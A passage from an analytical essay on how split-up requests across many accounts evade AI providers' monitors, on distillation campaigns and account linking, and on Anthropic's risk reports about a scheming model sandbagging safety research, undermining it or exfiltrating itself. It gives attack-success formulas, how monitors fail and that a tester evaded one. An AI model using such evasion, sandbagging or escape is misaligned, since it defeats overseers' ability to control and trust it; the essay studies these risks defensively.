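5. If the monitor allows all three requests, the attacker in the first world gets everything. If it blocks one, it also turns away an innocent stranger in the second world.

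These steps don't depend on how the monitor works. Sun and colleagues allow their ideal defender unlimited computing power, the complete history of requests, correct labels for every linkable group, and exact knowledge of which pieces each request would supply. None of this helps the defender tell the two worlds apart, because all of it is the same in both. More computation can extract information from the record, but the record doesn't show who combines the answers.

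Reading the model's draft answers doesn't help either, since the same requests produce the same drafts. Reading drafts helped TurnGate because it already had the whole conversation. A filter could still make an answer less useful, but it would change the innocent stranger's answer in the same way.

The argument rules out certainty, but a monitor can still make good guesses. Three accounts that open within a minute of each other and write in the same odd style probably belong to one person, and the ideal defender can use such clues. The number of innocent people a service must turn away depends on how closely they resemble the attacker.

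### The price of stopping a single attempt

In the hardest case, innocent users want the same pieces as the attacker, and nothing in the record distinguishes these users from the attacker. The attacker gets one attempt at each piece.

The tasks in the experiment need about four pieces each. If a service blocks a random 1% of the requests for such pieces, each piece gets through with probability 0.99, and all four get through with probability

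$$0.99^4 \approx 0.96.$$

About 96% of attacks succeed. The service can do slightly better by concentrating on the piece of each task that the fewest innocent users want. Let D be the number of innocent requests for these rarest pieces, added up over all tasks, and B the number of innocent requests that the service is willing to block. Sun and colleagues prove that the lowest attack success rate it can guarantee for every task is

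$$\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right).$$

The best policy amounts to blocking the rarest piece of every task some of the time. In the test collection of 11,393 innocent requests, blocking 1%, or about 114, still lets through 94% of attacks. To stop every attack, the service would have to block 1,998 innocent requests (D), or 17.5%.

A service can block fewer innocent requests if it leaves some tasks unprotected. It could stop attacks on a quarter of the tasks by blocking 2.2% of innocent requests. It also helps the defender when harmful tasks have pieces in common, because blocking one piece can then stop several attacks. When the researchers assumed that 80% of the pieces were shared between tasks, the proportion of innocent requests blocked to stop every attack fell to 13.4%.

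The service can stop the attacker while refusing far fewer innocent requests if innocent users come back. For example, everyone with an innocent reason to want C might be an established customer who asks for it often, while the attacker uses a new account. The service can then refuse the first request for C from any new account. This blocks the attacker's only request, while a customer who asks 200 times loses one answer, or half a percent of the total.

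When innocent users were grouped in this favourable way, the ideal defender stopped every one-attempt attack by blocking about 0.8% of innocent requests. When each innocent user arrived through a new account, the defender had to block 17.5% of innocent requests for the same protection, even though the requests were identical.

Real services lie in between. A company that sells to a few long-standing business customers is closer to the favourable case than a free chatbot that thousands of people join every day. In 800 randomly generated groupings, a defender allowed to block 1% of innocent requests typically let through 80% of attacks, and the middle 90% of results ranged from 36% to 91%. These figures don't estimate results for any real service, because public data contain neither reliable account links nor information about who pools answers.

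### Why a second attempt changes the result

The favourable case doesn't hold when the attacker can try repeatedly. With the same 1% limit, attack success rises from zero with one attempt to 37% with two and 92% with sixteen. To stop a persistent attacker, the service has to refuse every attempt at the chosen piece. Innocent users it can't distinguish from the attacker also retry, so it refuses them repeatedly and soon reaches its limit.

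This part of the result depends on how we count the harm to innocent users. If sixteen refusals of one person count as sixteen wrongful blocks, retries greatly increase the harm counted against the defender. Sun and colleagues also calculate the harm by counting each innocent user once, and only if that user never gets an answer. The formula then no longer depends on the number of attempts. Someone who gets sixteen refusals is worse off than someone who gets one, but hardly sixteen times worse off, so a sensible measure probably lies between these two counts.

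Retries do more damage to a monitor that treats each attempt as if it were the first. If an attempt gets through with probability r, and the attacker needs n pieces and has R attempts at each, the chance of success is

$$\left[1-(1-r)^R\right]^n.$$

Suppose a monitor blocks half of an attacker's requests and the task needs four pieces. With one attempt at each piece, the attacker succeeds 6% of the time, and with five attempts at each, 88% of the time. As the number of attempts per piece, R, grows, the probability of success approaches 1 unless r, the chance that a request gets through, is zero for at least one piece. Making r zero means refusing that piece to everyone, however they phrase the request, which again denies it to legitimate users.

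Attackers can also learn from which requests the service allows or blocks. In simulations, this feedback raised median attack success from 47.2% to 99.4%. An attacker who already knew each kind of request's true chance of passing the monitor reached 99.8%, so the feedback alone provided nearly all the useful information.

The service can't learn in the same way. The attacker needs to know whether a request got through, and they find out. The service knows that it blocked someone but can't tell whether that person was an attacker.

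### Ninety-one tasks and ten policies

For the experiment, Sun and colleagues created programming tasks with an unauthorised purpose and ran them only in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. The attacker's own model, a version of Qwen3.5-35B that does not refuse requests, could complete a task only by splitting it and getting help from the protected service. Automatic tests checked that each piece of code worked and that the pieces worked together. The main collection has 91 tasks made up of 365 pieces, which the researchers call operations.

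They then generated 11,393 matched innocent requests. Each had a harmless setting but produced code that passed the same test as one of the attacker's pieces. They also used 1.5 million ordinary requests unrelated to the tasks, mostly from a public collection of chatbot conversations. A policy could block at most 1% of the matched requests and 0.5% of the ordinary ones.

The researchers repeatedly changed which of the matching requests belonged to the attacker and left everything else the same, so that a monitor couldn't succeed by recognising a writing style. This precaution was necessary because every innocent request began with the same 162 characters, which the attacker's original requests lacked. Several monitors could distinguish the two sets almost perfectly until the researchers removed that text. But the swapping also builds the theory's hardest assumption into the test, so the results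 can't show how closely real attackers resemble innocent users.

The ten policies include a baseline with no defence and two classifiers that judge each request alone. Six are stateful monitors. Three of these imitate designs from earlier research: the sequential monitor for split tasks, the two-model method from *Paranoid Monitors*, and the clustering of related requests across accounts by Brown and colleagues. A fourth is a monitor for traffic without account information, which *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) had presented four months earlier. The last policy has a perfect list of the pieces that each request supplies, which no real service has.

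The table shows the results for one attempt on a set of test tasks. The researchers chose each policy's settings on other tasks, so some policies exceeded the 1% limit on the test tasks.

| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Matched innocent requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Classifier based on word patterns | 94.6% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian, a safety classifier | 100% | 0% |
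| TwinGate | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering across accounts | 100% | 0% |
| Sequential monitor with a running summary | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Model that compares requests with known harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% |
| Two-model method | 100% | 0% |
| Monitor that matches requests to known pieces | 93.9% | 1.4% |
| Perfect list of pieces, one record for all users | 0% | 22.3% |

Only the last policy stopped the attacks, and it blocked more than a fifth of the matched innocent requests. It keeps one record for the whole service and refuses any request that would complete a task. Once users have between them obtained three pieces of a four-piece task, nobody can get the fourth. The policy therefore bans roughly one piece of each task, which is not always the rarest piece.

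When the researchers gave the same policy a separate record for each group of requests that could be linked, it blocked no innocent requests but let through every attacker who used a new identity for each piece. A reference policy given the identity of whoever was combining the answers stopped every attack and blocked no innocent requests. These comparisons are the best evidence in the experiment, because the policies all identify the pieces perfectly and differ only in how they group the requests.

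The failure of the ordinary monitors is less informative. Four of them relied on a very small, two-billion-parameter language model that read at most 400 characters of each request. The requests were typically over 6,000 characters long, and in nearly all the innocent ones the question began after those 400 characters. A stronger model that read everything would surely recognise the pieces better, but the perfect list shows that recognition alone would not be enough when innocent users want the same pieces.

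The researchers also tested 11 families of tasks that were new to the monitors. With many innocent requests for every attack request, each policy that stayed within both limits let through at least 99% of attacks on the first attempt and all of them within two attempts. With only one innocent request per attack request, the sequential monitor held attack success to 40% with one attempt and 84% with five. So even a weak monitor can help if few innocent people make requests like the attacker's.

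Whether it is unacceptable to block a fifth of the matched requests also depends on how common those requests are. In one simulated traffic stream, they made up only 0.06% of the total. Stopping every attack there with the perfect list would wrongly block about one request in 6,500. Sun and colleagues object that adding ordinary traffic makes the policy's harm look small, when the same people still lose their answers. That is true, but a company might accept this harm to prevent a catastrophe. The harder problem is that the company would need a complete list of harmful tasks and near-perfect recognition of their pieces.

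### How TwinGate could do so well before

TwinGate failed completely in this test, which is surprising because it had performed well in April. In that earlier test, it caught at least one request in more than 76% of attacks while blocking fewer than 0.2% of innocent requests. When attackers knew everything about the system and tried to get around it, they succeeded 18% of the time, compared with about 99% without a defence. The two papers share a lead author.

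TwinGate turns each request into two lists of numbers. One represents the request's literal meaning, and the other, produced by a specially trained model, is meant to represent the harmful goal the request might serve. If a new request closely repeats an old one, TwinGate repeats its earlier decision. Otherwise, it blocks the new request if any earlier one had a similar presumed goal. It ignores who sent either request. When it caught an attack, it did so on average at the second or third request.

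This works only if unrelated innocent people seldom ask for the pieces of a harmful task. One attack in the *TwinGate* paper divides an arson plan into three general questions about electrical wiring and fires. If an electrician asks one of them and a fire investigator asks another, TwinGate may treat the second as part of an attack. Its April test contained few such cases. The harmful tasks came from collections of dangerous requests and the innocent ones from general collections of instructions and conversations, so TwinGate mostly had to separate dangerous subjects from ordinary ones. That is much easier than separating two people who ask for the same information.

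However, the 100% in the later test makes TwinGate look worse than it is. The researchers used the published version without retraining it for these programming tasks, and at first it read only about 4% of each request. When they corrected this, it was moderately good at telling the relevant pieces from ordinary traffic. It still could not block anything without exceeding one of the limits, because nearly every request looked extremely similar to an earlier one.

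Brown and colleagues' results for monitoring across accounts need the same caution, because their innocent traffic consisted of ordinary programming and web tasks, while the attacks were hacking exercises. With ten innocent conversations for every harmful one, their monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks, compared with 75% for a standard monitor at a similar false alarm rate. Both did worse in the hundred-to-one mix described earlier. The researchers write that monitoring across accounts "does not solve" distributed misuse.

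### How realistic the assumptions are

The first assumption is that attackers can easily get new identities. Phone verification does little to prevent this. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (December 2025), getting a fake account past a text-message check cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan. With no defense in place, an attack on the 11 new families needed between three and four identities on average, which at these prices would cost less than a dollar in the United States and about $17 in Japan.

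These prices cover online platforms in general, and a purchased verification doesn't always work. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large supplier's service succeeded 21% of the time and another's over 90%. AI companies can also ask for more than a phone number, but Qian reports that resellers of AI access can replace a banned account within hours, despite the identity checks some users now face.

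Even when accounts are cheap, the AI company may still be able to link them. If ten accounts share a network address or a payment card, they belong to one user, and the theory lets the defender use that information. A reseller is more useful to an attacker because its accounts carry many customers' traffic, so even if the AI company links all of them, it gets a mixture of unrelated people's requests.

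Free retries are a stronger assumption. If every refusal means losing an account, paying a fee or waiting a week, an attacker may give up long before the sixteenth attempt. Retries can also leave evidence. When Brown and colleagues had six people attack their monitor for two months, the attackers kept reusing variants of the same attack, even when they changed user names, and the monitor flagged their requests more often as related activity accumulated. A determined attacker can still hide much of this evidence, as the researchers acknowledge, but ordinary criminals may not bother.

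Real tasks also don't always divide cleanly. Sun and colleagues started their main screening with 491 tasks, each designed to have two to six separate parts. Only 262 could be completed from separate answers, even with no monitor present. The 91 tasks in the main collection come from those 262, so a 100% success rate means that every attack already known to work got past the monitor, not that an attacker could split any task. Isak and Dressman likewise found that some of their split attacks failed because the agent lacked the context to finish its part.

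Some difficult tasks can be split, however. In the study of monitoring across accounts, a weaker model working alone solved none of a set of hard hacking exercises. It solved 37% to 40% of them when it directed agents running GPT-5.2, none of which knew the overall goal. Although most attempts failed, an attacker may need only one to succeed.

By design, the proof also excludes evidence from outside the service. In real investigations, tips from journalists or files on a criminal's computer have revealed what the requests alone did not. Such evidence can distinguish the two worlds, but it often arrives only after the attacker has the answers.

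### What would change the result

Sun and colleagues list several measures that their proof doesn't cover. Some limit what people can do with the answers. A service can authorise a user for one specific purpose, restrict an agent's tools, control when it releases results, or run code in its own sandbox. If the finished program can run only in that sandbox, the attacker has to combine the pieces where the service can examine them. A sandbox works better for software than for advice, which a user can read and remember.

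Other measures provide evidence about who receives the answers or make it harder to create new identities and retry. The researchers mention reliable links between accounts, reputation, payment, rate limits, records of where answers go, and trustworthy reports of what happened afterwards. They also mention credentials that protect privacy, such as one that proves a user is a single person without revealing who.

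Such credentials need an issuer that people trust. *Clear Human Web* (2026) cites a result by the computer scientist John Douceur that, without a central authority to certify identities, one party can always pose as many parties.

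## Linking accounts in practice: copied models, identity checks and privacy

AI companies already work hard to link accounts, partly because competitors use thousands of accounts at a time to copy their models. Competitors do this through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but a competitor can also distil another company's model by buying its answers.

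Each request in such a campaign can look ordinary. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes an example prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. An honest analyst might write the same prompt. The purpose becomes clear only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

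A distiller needs a large number of good answers rather than any particular one, unlike someone carrying out a decomposition attack, so refusing a single request achieves almost nothing. But a company that discovers the campaign halfway through can still withhold the other half of the answers.

### Thousands of accounts with modest use

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported a larger campaign that spring, which Anthropic attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes two smaller cases, one at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. In the Anthropic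 case, Moonshot relayed its own customers' requests to Claude.

| Company reporting | Campaign | Accounts | Requests or exchanges | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | about 24,000 | over 16 million | about 670 |
| Anthropic | Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | almost 25,000 | over 28.8 million | about 1,150 |
| Anthropic | Moonshot, ten days | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | about 56 |
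| OpenAI | 24 and 25 July | over 4,000 | 16,000 | about 4 |

The Alibaba campaign lasted 45 days, so each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which a busy office worker could easily match. Some accounts may have been very active, but with averages this low, a limit on each account's use would probably have done little.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported more than 100,000 prompts in one campaign against Google's Gemini models, but did not give the number of accounts. By November, OpenAI was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

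Anthropic linked accounts through network addresses, technical data attached to the requests, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Other companies had sometimes seen the same activity on their own services. In the Moonshot campaign that Anthropic disclosed in February, some of the technical data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. A more careful group could avoid leaving identifying data of this kind.

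Linking accounts doesn't always reveal who receives the answers. In July, OpenAI found related prompts from more than 15,000 users. It attributed a core group to people associated with Moonshot but, according to ANI's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, could not tell whether a single actor was behind all the prompts. Resellers make the recipient harder to identify. Anthropic found one network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

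Linking accounts hasn't stopped the campaigns either. Anthropic had already built tools to detect coordinated accounts when it published its February post, and the Alibaba campaign began two months later.

### A disputed harm

On 8 September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and says the Chinese government probably knew about it. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusation a deliberate attack on the country's AI industry, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

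Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, calls the details about each company unusually specific. Some of them are inconsistent. The advisory dates DeepSeek's collection from late 2024 to mid-2025, but its list of copied models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. This discrepancy doesn't refute the main accusation, which matches what the American companies had reported, but it is a reason not to rely on every entry.

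Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, as Reuters noted in a November 2026 investigation that NDTV republished as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a Georgetown University research centre, therefore describes distillation campaigns as a breach of contract in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). US export controls don't cover the campaigns either. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, quotes Kevin Wolf, a former senior export official, as saying that sending questions to a model is not exporting it.

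People also disagree about how much the copying achieves. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner thinks there is too little public evidence to tell how large a role copying plays, but doubts it is the main reason. Moonshot denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation.

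The American companies have a commercial interest in stopping their competitors, but they also make a safety argument. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a student model can learn to find software flaws without learning to refuse criminals. OpenAI tested part of this by training two copies of a student model on programming and defensive security tasks. One learned from the teacher's exact reasoning and the other from what an ordinary user would see, including summaries of that reasoning. After the first stage of training, the student with the exact reasoning usually did better at cyber tasks. After further training, it did better only when it could use the most computing power, and did worse with less. Hiding the reasoning may limit the transfer of dangerous skills, but the evidence is mixed, and a student can also learn from visible answers.

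### Why size leaves a trace

Suppose a service normally receives λ requests of a certain kind each day. If they arrive independently, the daily number varies by roughly √λ around its average. A campaign that adds n requests in a day therefore stands out from the normal variation by a factor of about

$$\frac{n}{\sqrt{\lambda}}.$$

With λ at 10,000, the normal variation is about 100 requests. OpenAI's July campaign averaged 8,000 requests a day during its peak, which is 80 times the normal variation. An attacker who asks for four pieces in a day adds 0.04 times the normal variation, which nobody could notice. Real traffic varies more than this, so a campaign has to be larger to stand out, but the difference between the two cases is still very large.

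The companies' success against distillation is weak evidence that they could catch a small decomposition attack, because distillers have to send many queries, which produces repeated wording, shared payment cards and synchronised timing. A person who needs only four answers can ask for them by hand from four unrelated accounts, and Sun and colleagues' proof covers this situation.

Distillation can also be useful at a fairly small scale. Reuters found a 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's models. They described this openly, but a collection of that size would be much easier to hide than 28.8 million requests.

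### Checking who the users are

The September advisory recommends stronger identity verification, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). If every account requires a different person's passport, an attacker can't easily open four accounts. In 2025, OpenAI introduced a check of this kind for organisations that wanted to use some of its most advanced models through its programming interface. Someone had to submit a government identity document, and each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days.

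An identity check can confirm that a real person opened an account, but not that they keep the answers to themselves. A large company can have hundreds of employees register under their own names, and a criminal can pay strangers to do the same. The check is most effective against people acting alone, who probably include many of those who would try to build a weapon or commit fraud with a chatbot's help.

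Identity checks also affect people who aren't misusing the service. Some people ask AI models about an illness, an abusive partner or a crime at work because they don't have to give their name. Others have no document that the service accepts. Identity documents can also be stolen from the companies that collect them. In October 2025 the messaging service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents from one of its contractors.

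A company can reduce these burdens by asking for proof of identity only in sensitive fields. Most users would remain unverified, but a biologist who wanted detailed help with dangerous pathogens would have to show who they were and where they worked. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah and colleagues, likewise proposes restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted users. The burden falls mainly on specialists, and most heavily on students, independent researchers and people at little-known institutions, who may be honest but find it hard to prove.

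Anthropic found that distillers most often set up fraudulent accounts through its special-access programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and it tightened verification for all three.

Resellers undermine any check on users because the AI company verifies only the reseller. From 20 November 2026, services that give others direct access to OpenAI's models need its prior approval, according to Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026). Applications that use a model only for a feature of their own are exempt. The rule gives OpenAI a reason to close unapproved services, but OpenAI has to find them first.

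### When the link is wrong

Toner warns that many measures against distillation are likely to flag legitimate activity too. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 reported in *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) that users complained of mass bans at OpenAI on 8 November 2026. Many of the accounts had been shared or resold, but some people said they had lost accounts that only they used, in one case just for reading papers on the free version. OpenAI had not confirmed or explained the bans, so the number of mistaken bans is unknown.

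In an earlier, clearer case, OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" over reverse engineering (taking software apart to learn how it works). Eleven days later it apologised and restored the account. During a ban, a user can lose access to old conversations and unfinished work.

A banned user at least knows that something is wrong. The US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers and moving their requests to weaker models without notice. Secrecy makes it harder for a distiller to respond, but a wrongly suspected scientist or programmer would get worse answers without knowing there was anything to appeal. That harm is hard to justify when the only evidence is that a user's activity statistically resembles a distillation campaign.

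### Sharing warnings and keeping records

An attacker can spread a task over several companies as well as several accounts. In September, the US agencies recommended comparing activity across model developers, cloud services and resellers. OpenAI shared its findings about the July campaign through government channels and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the White House announced in April that it would warn American AI companies about foreign distillation attempts and help them coordinate.

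Companies can share network addresses and other technical signs without sharing anyone's conversations, so the loss of privacy is fairly small. But a mistaken warning can lock an innocent person out of several services at once, and the company that receives it may have no way to check the reasons behind it. Sharing also can't reveal the part of a task that an attacker completes with a model on their own computer.

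Longer retention would help against patient attackers. If a service deletes its records after 30 days and someone asks for one piece every two months, the service never has more than one of those requests on file. Companies already keep some records longer than others. Under its 2025 privacy terms, Anthropic could keep conversations for up to two years if its systems had flagged them as violations. Keeping only flagged conversations longer does little against a well-split task, because the early requests give no reason for a flag.

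As a compromise, the service could delete the conversations and keep only Isak and Dressman's inventory of the components each user had obtained. The inventory would reveal much less than a full history, but an entry marking someone as having two thirds of a weapon could still do a lot of damage if it leaked or was wrong.

Retained conversations can also end up in court. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI over copyright. In November 2025 they won an order requiring the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who had no part in the dispute.

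### What banks learned about splitting

US banking law has dealt with a similar problem for decades. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 led to a rule that banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. To avoid these reports, people began splitting large deposits into smaller ones, a practice called structuring. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to split transactions to avoid the report, even when the money is legal. Banks must also add up each person's cash deposits over a business day and report patterns that suggest structuring.

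The law combines a threshold, a duty to link related transactions and a ban on deliberate splitting. Under it, financial institutions filed about 20.8 million reports of large cash transactions in the 2023 fiscal year. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, found in 2024 that law enforcement agencies had accessed only about 5% of the reports filed over the previous decade. The threshold has stayed at $10,000 while prices have risen about sevenfold, so it now covers many more ordinary transactions. Most of the reports concern people whom nobody investigates, though an unread report can still be useful later or deter a criminal.

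The ban on splitting deposits has harmed some innocent people more directly. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax matters examined a sample of structuring cases in which the tax authority had seized money, and found that the money came from legal sources in about nine out of ten. Some small-business owners had ordinary reasons for making deposits below $10,000. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019.

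A similar rule for AI would suit distillation better than decomposition attacks. A provider can count a distiller's requests much as a bank adds up cash deposits, but four questions about locks, alarms and timetables have no meaningful total. Banks also know their customers' names, so AI providers would need the identity checks before they could be required to add up each customer's requests. A ban on splitting would also depend on proof of intent, since people routinely divide their work into separate conversations, often just to keep it tidy.

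### Defending somewhere else

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that the provider should carry most of this burden. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that whether an output is dangerous usually depends on context the model doesn't have. A persuasive email written by a model could be used for marketing or phishing, and the dangerous part may be a link that the sender adds later. They conclude that defences belong mainly where the harm would occur. An email service can examine the finished message, including the link, without knowing who wrote it or which model helped.

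This is a good defense against many decomposition attacks. The email filter checks the assembled message, so it doesn't have to link accounts or identify honest users. It also works against text from an open-weight model, which no provider monitors.

Defenders of provider safeguards reply that some harms offer no comparable place to intervene. OpenAI points to biology, where a model that assists researchers could also help someone develop a dangerous pathogen. Suppliers of biological materials can screen orders and health services can prepare for outbreaks, but if those measures fail, the harm may be very large. A provider may also notice an attempt weeks before anyone else could. Distillation is an extreme case, because once a competitor has the answers, it can train the student on its own computers, where the teacher's provider can't intervene.

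The two positions conflict less if the decision to check identity depends on the type of harm. Email services already filter phishing, so requiring every chatbot user to show a passport would add little protection against it while greatly reducing privacy. Verified access is easier to justify for a small set of biological requests that few people need to make and that could contribute to mass deaths, even though it will sometimes turn away honest scientists.

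## Diffuse and concentrated sabotage by a scheming model: Anthropic's risk reports

Identity checks don't help when the company's own model is splitting up the harmful goal. A scheming model would work on the company's computers, so the company could easily link its actions to each other. It would be much harder for the company to tell whether those actions were sabotage or mistakes.

Suppose a cook wants the restaurant where they work to fail. They could oversalt one dish in twenty for a year. Each salty dish would do little damage and wouldn't prove sabotage, because honest cooks also make mistakes. Or they could switch off the freezer the night before a wedding. That takes one action, but anyone who saw it would know something was wrong.

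Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are scheming, calls these diffuse and concentrated threats. A diffuse threat needs many bad actions, each only weak evidence of bad intent. In a concentrated threat, one or a few actions are enough, and each is strong evidence of bad intent if someone sees it. The two are ends of a spectrum, and a cook who ruins the main course on five important evenings is somewhere in the middle.

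### Four assessments in ten months

Anthropic has made the most detailed public attempt to apply this distinction to real models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the first assessment, written as practice for possible future obligations under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks. The February 2026 *Risk Report* was the first required by a new version of the policy. The *Alignment Risk Update* followed in April 2026 and covered Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected customers could use. The August 2026 *Risk Report* covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called "Model 2".

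| Date | Main models covered | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | very low, but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2" | low |

These ratings concern actions that would make a later catastrophe much more likely, for instance by raising its probability by half, rather than actions that would cause one directly. A model could do this by weakening the company's safety research, without hurting anyone at the time.

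In February, Anthropic included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations among the possible causes, but in April it excluded honest mistakes. The narrower definition makes sense if the aim is to assess a model's motives, but it makes the rating harder to check, because someone who finds a serious bug in a safety experiment often can't tell whether it was an honest mistake.

To do harm, a model has to attempt it, and the attempt has to succeed despite the safeguards. The August report divides the risk further. For each kind of misalignment, it considers

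$$\text{risk} = P \times H \times u,$$

where P is the probability that the misalignment occurs, H is the harm to expect if it does, and u is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic adds this up over three kinds: misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that appears across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the document, accepts the formula as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its terms. Anthropic doesn't put numbers on them either. It argues in words that each product is small.

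### Many small failures or a few large ones

The February and August reports cover eight routes to serious harm. The April report covers six and leaves out sabotage inside other AI developers and governments, because few outsiders could use Mythos Preview. Three of the six show most clearly how the number of bad actions affects the defence. In April, Anthropic described them roughly as follows.

| Route to harm | Bad actions needed | Difficulty | Rating of monitoring |
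|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging on safety research | very many | each one is simple | weak |
| Targeted undermining of safety research | a small, well-chosen set | needs judgement and subtlety | moderate |
| Self-exfiltration | a few very suspicious ones to get out, then a long operation | needs planning and knowledge of the company's systems | weak |

Sandbagging means deliberately performing worse than one could. A model that sandbagged on safety research might write buggy code, run slow experiments or pursue unpromising ideas more often than its general ability would predict. A habit of taking easy opportunities to do poor work would be enough, without any plan. The model would have to do this very often, because a single lapse wouldn't ruin a research programme. It would also have to keep its failures within the range that researchers expect from its work elsewhere.

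Monitoring is weak here because each failure looks like an ordinary error. Monitors at Anthropic also read the reasoning that Claude writes before it acts, but a model probably doesn't need to reason in words to do a simple task badly.

Anthropic therefore relies more on its staff's limited trust in Claude's work. They review its code and check important results because it makes plenty of innocent mistakes. For any project that is at least one employee's main priority, Anthropic thinks sandbagging is unlikely to lead to a fundamentally wrong conclusion, or to more than quadruple the time needed to implement a particular experiment or safeguard correctly. But a fourfold slowdown in safety work could itself be a serious harm if other research continued at its usual speed. Anthropic also expects this protection to weaken as models become more reliable and people check them less.

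Training also provides some protection. Anthropic trains its models on programming and machine-learning tasks with checkable results, so a model that deliberately does badly on them gets a lower reward. The resulting tendency to try hard probably carries over to safety research to some extent. Anthropic rates this as a weak factor because it doesn't train its models directly on safety tasks.

Targeted undermining means interfering in a few important places, such as by putting a bug in a critical system or false data in an experiment that will settle an argument. Each act would look fairly clearly wrong to anyone who examined it, and would have to get past the colleague using the model, the automated monitors that scan the model's logs and the reviewers of new code. Monitoring is less effective when the model suggests hypotheses or interprets results, because a poor interpretation doesn't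 show up as suspicious code.

Self-exfiltration is when a model copies itself to a computer outside the company's control. Its first steps would be the most suspicious actions in the table, yet Anthropic rates monitoring as weak against it, probably because even a quick alarm can come after the copy is already outside. Anthropic rates two other factors as moderate, namely that the model seems to have no goal of escaping and that it probably couldn't do much harm outside. Keeping a copy running would require buying or stealing computing power for a long time without getting caught, which Anthropic thought was near or beyond the limit of Mythos Preview's abilities.

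The monitors did well in many of Anthropic's tests. The April system flagged every record in a set invented to show a model behaving dangerously, and about 1% of ordinary internal traffic. But an employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system and found an approach that it almost never caught. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview would be unlikely to exploit such weaknesses because the model lacks information about them, and admits that its defence partly depends on this.

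A flag also doesn't guarantee that anyone investigates. A second stage discards about 95% of the flags from the main monitor, and around 30 summaries a week reach a researcher. Twice, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs from the company's computing clusters. The first stage flagged both incidents, but the second didn't pass them on, probably because it focuses on the most dangerous routes.

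### More harm, more evidence

Anthropic gives a general argument that weak monitoring might be good enough against diffuse sandbagging. The model would have to fail often and badly to do serious damage, and researchers who pay close attention to the quality of its work would notice.

The simplest arithmetic supports this. If each bad action independently has a probability q of getting flagged, the chance of at least one flag in n actions is

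$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

Even if q is only 1%, meaning the monitor misses 99% of bad actions, it has a 95% chance of flagging at least one when a plan requires 300 of them.

But the monitor also flags innocent work. If it flags 1% of ordinary actions, then 300 actions by an honest model also give a 95% chance of at least one flag. A flag is informative only if bad actions trigger it more often than innocent ones do. In a diffuse threat, each bad action looks much like an honest error, so the company has to compare flag rates.

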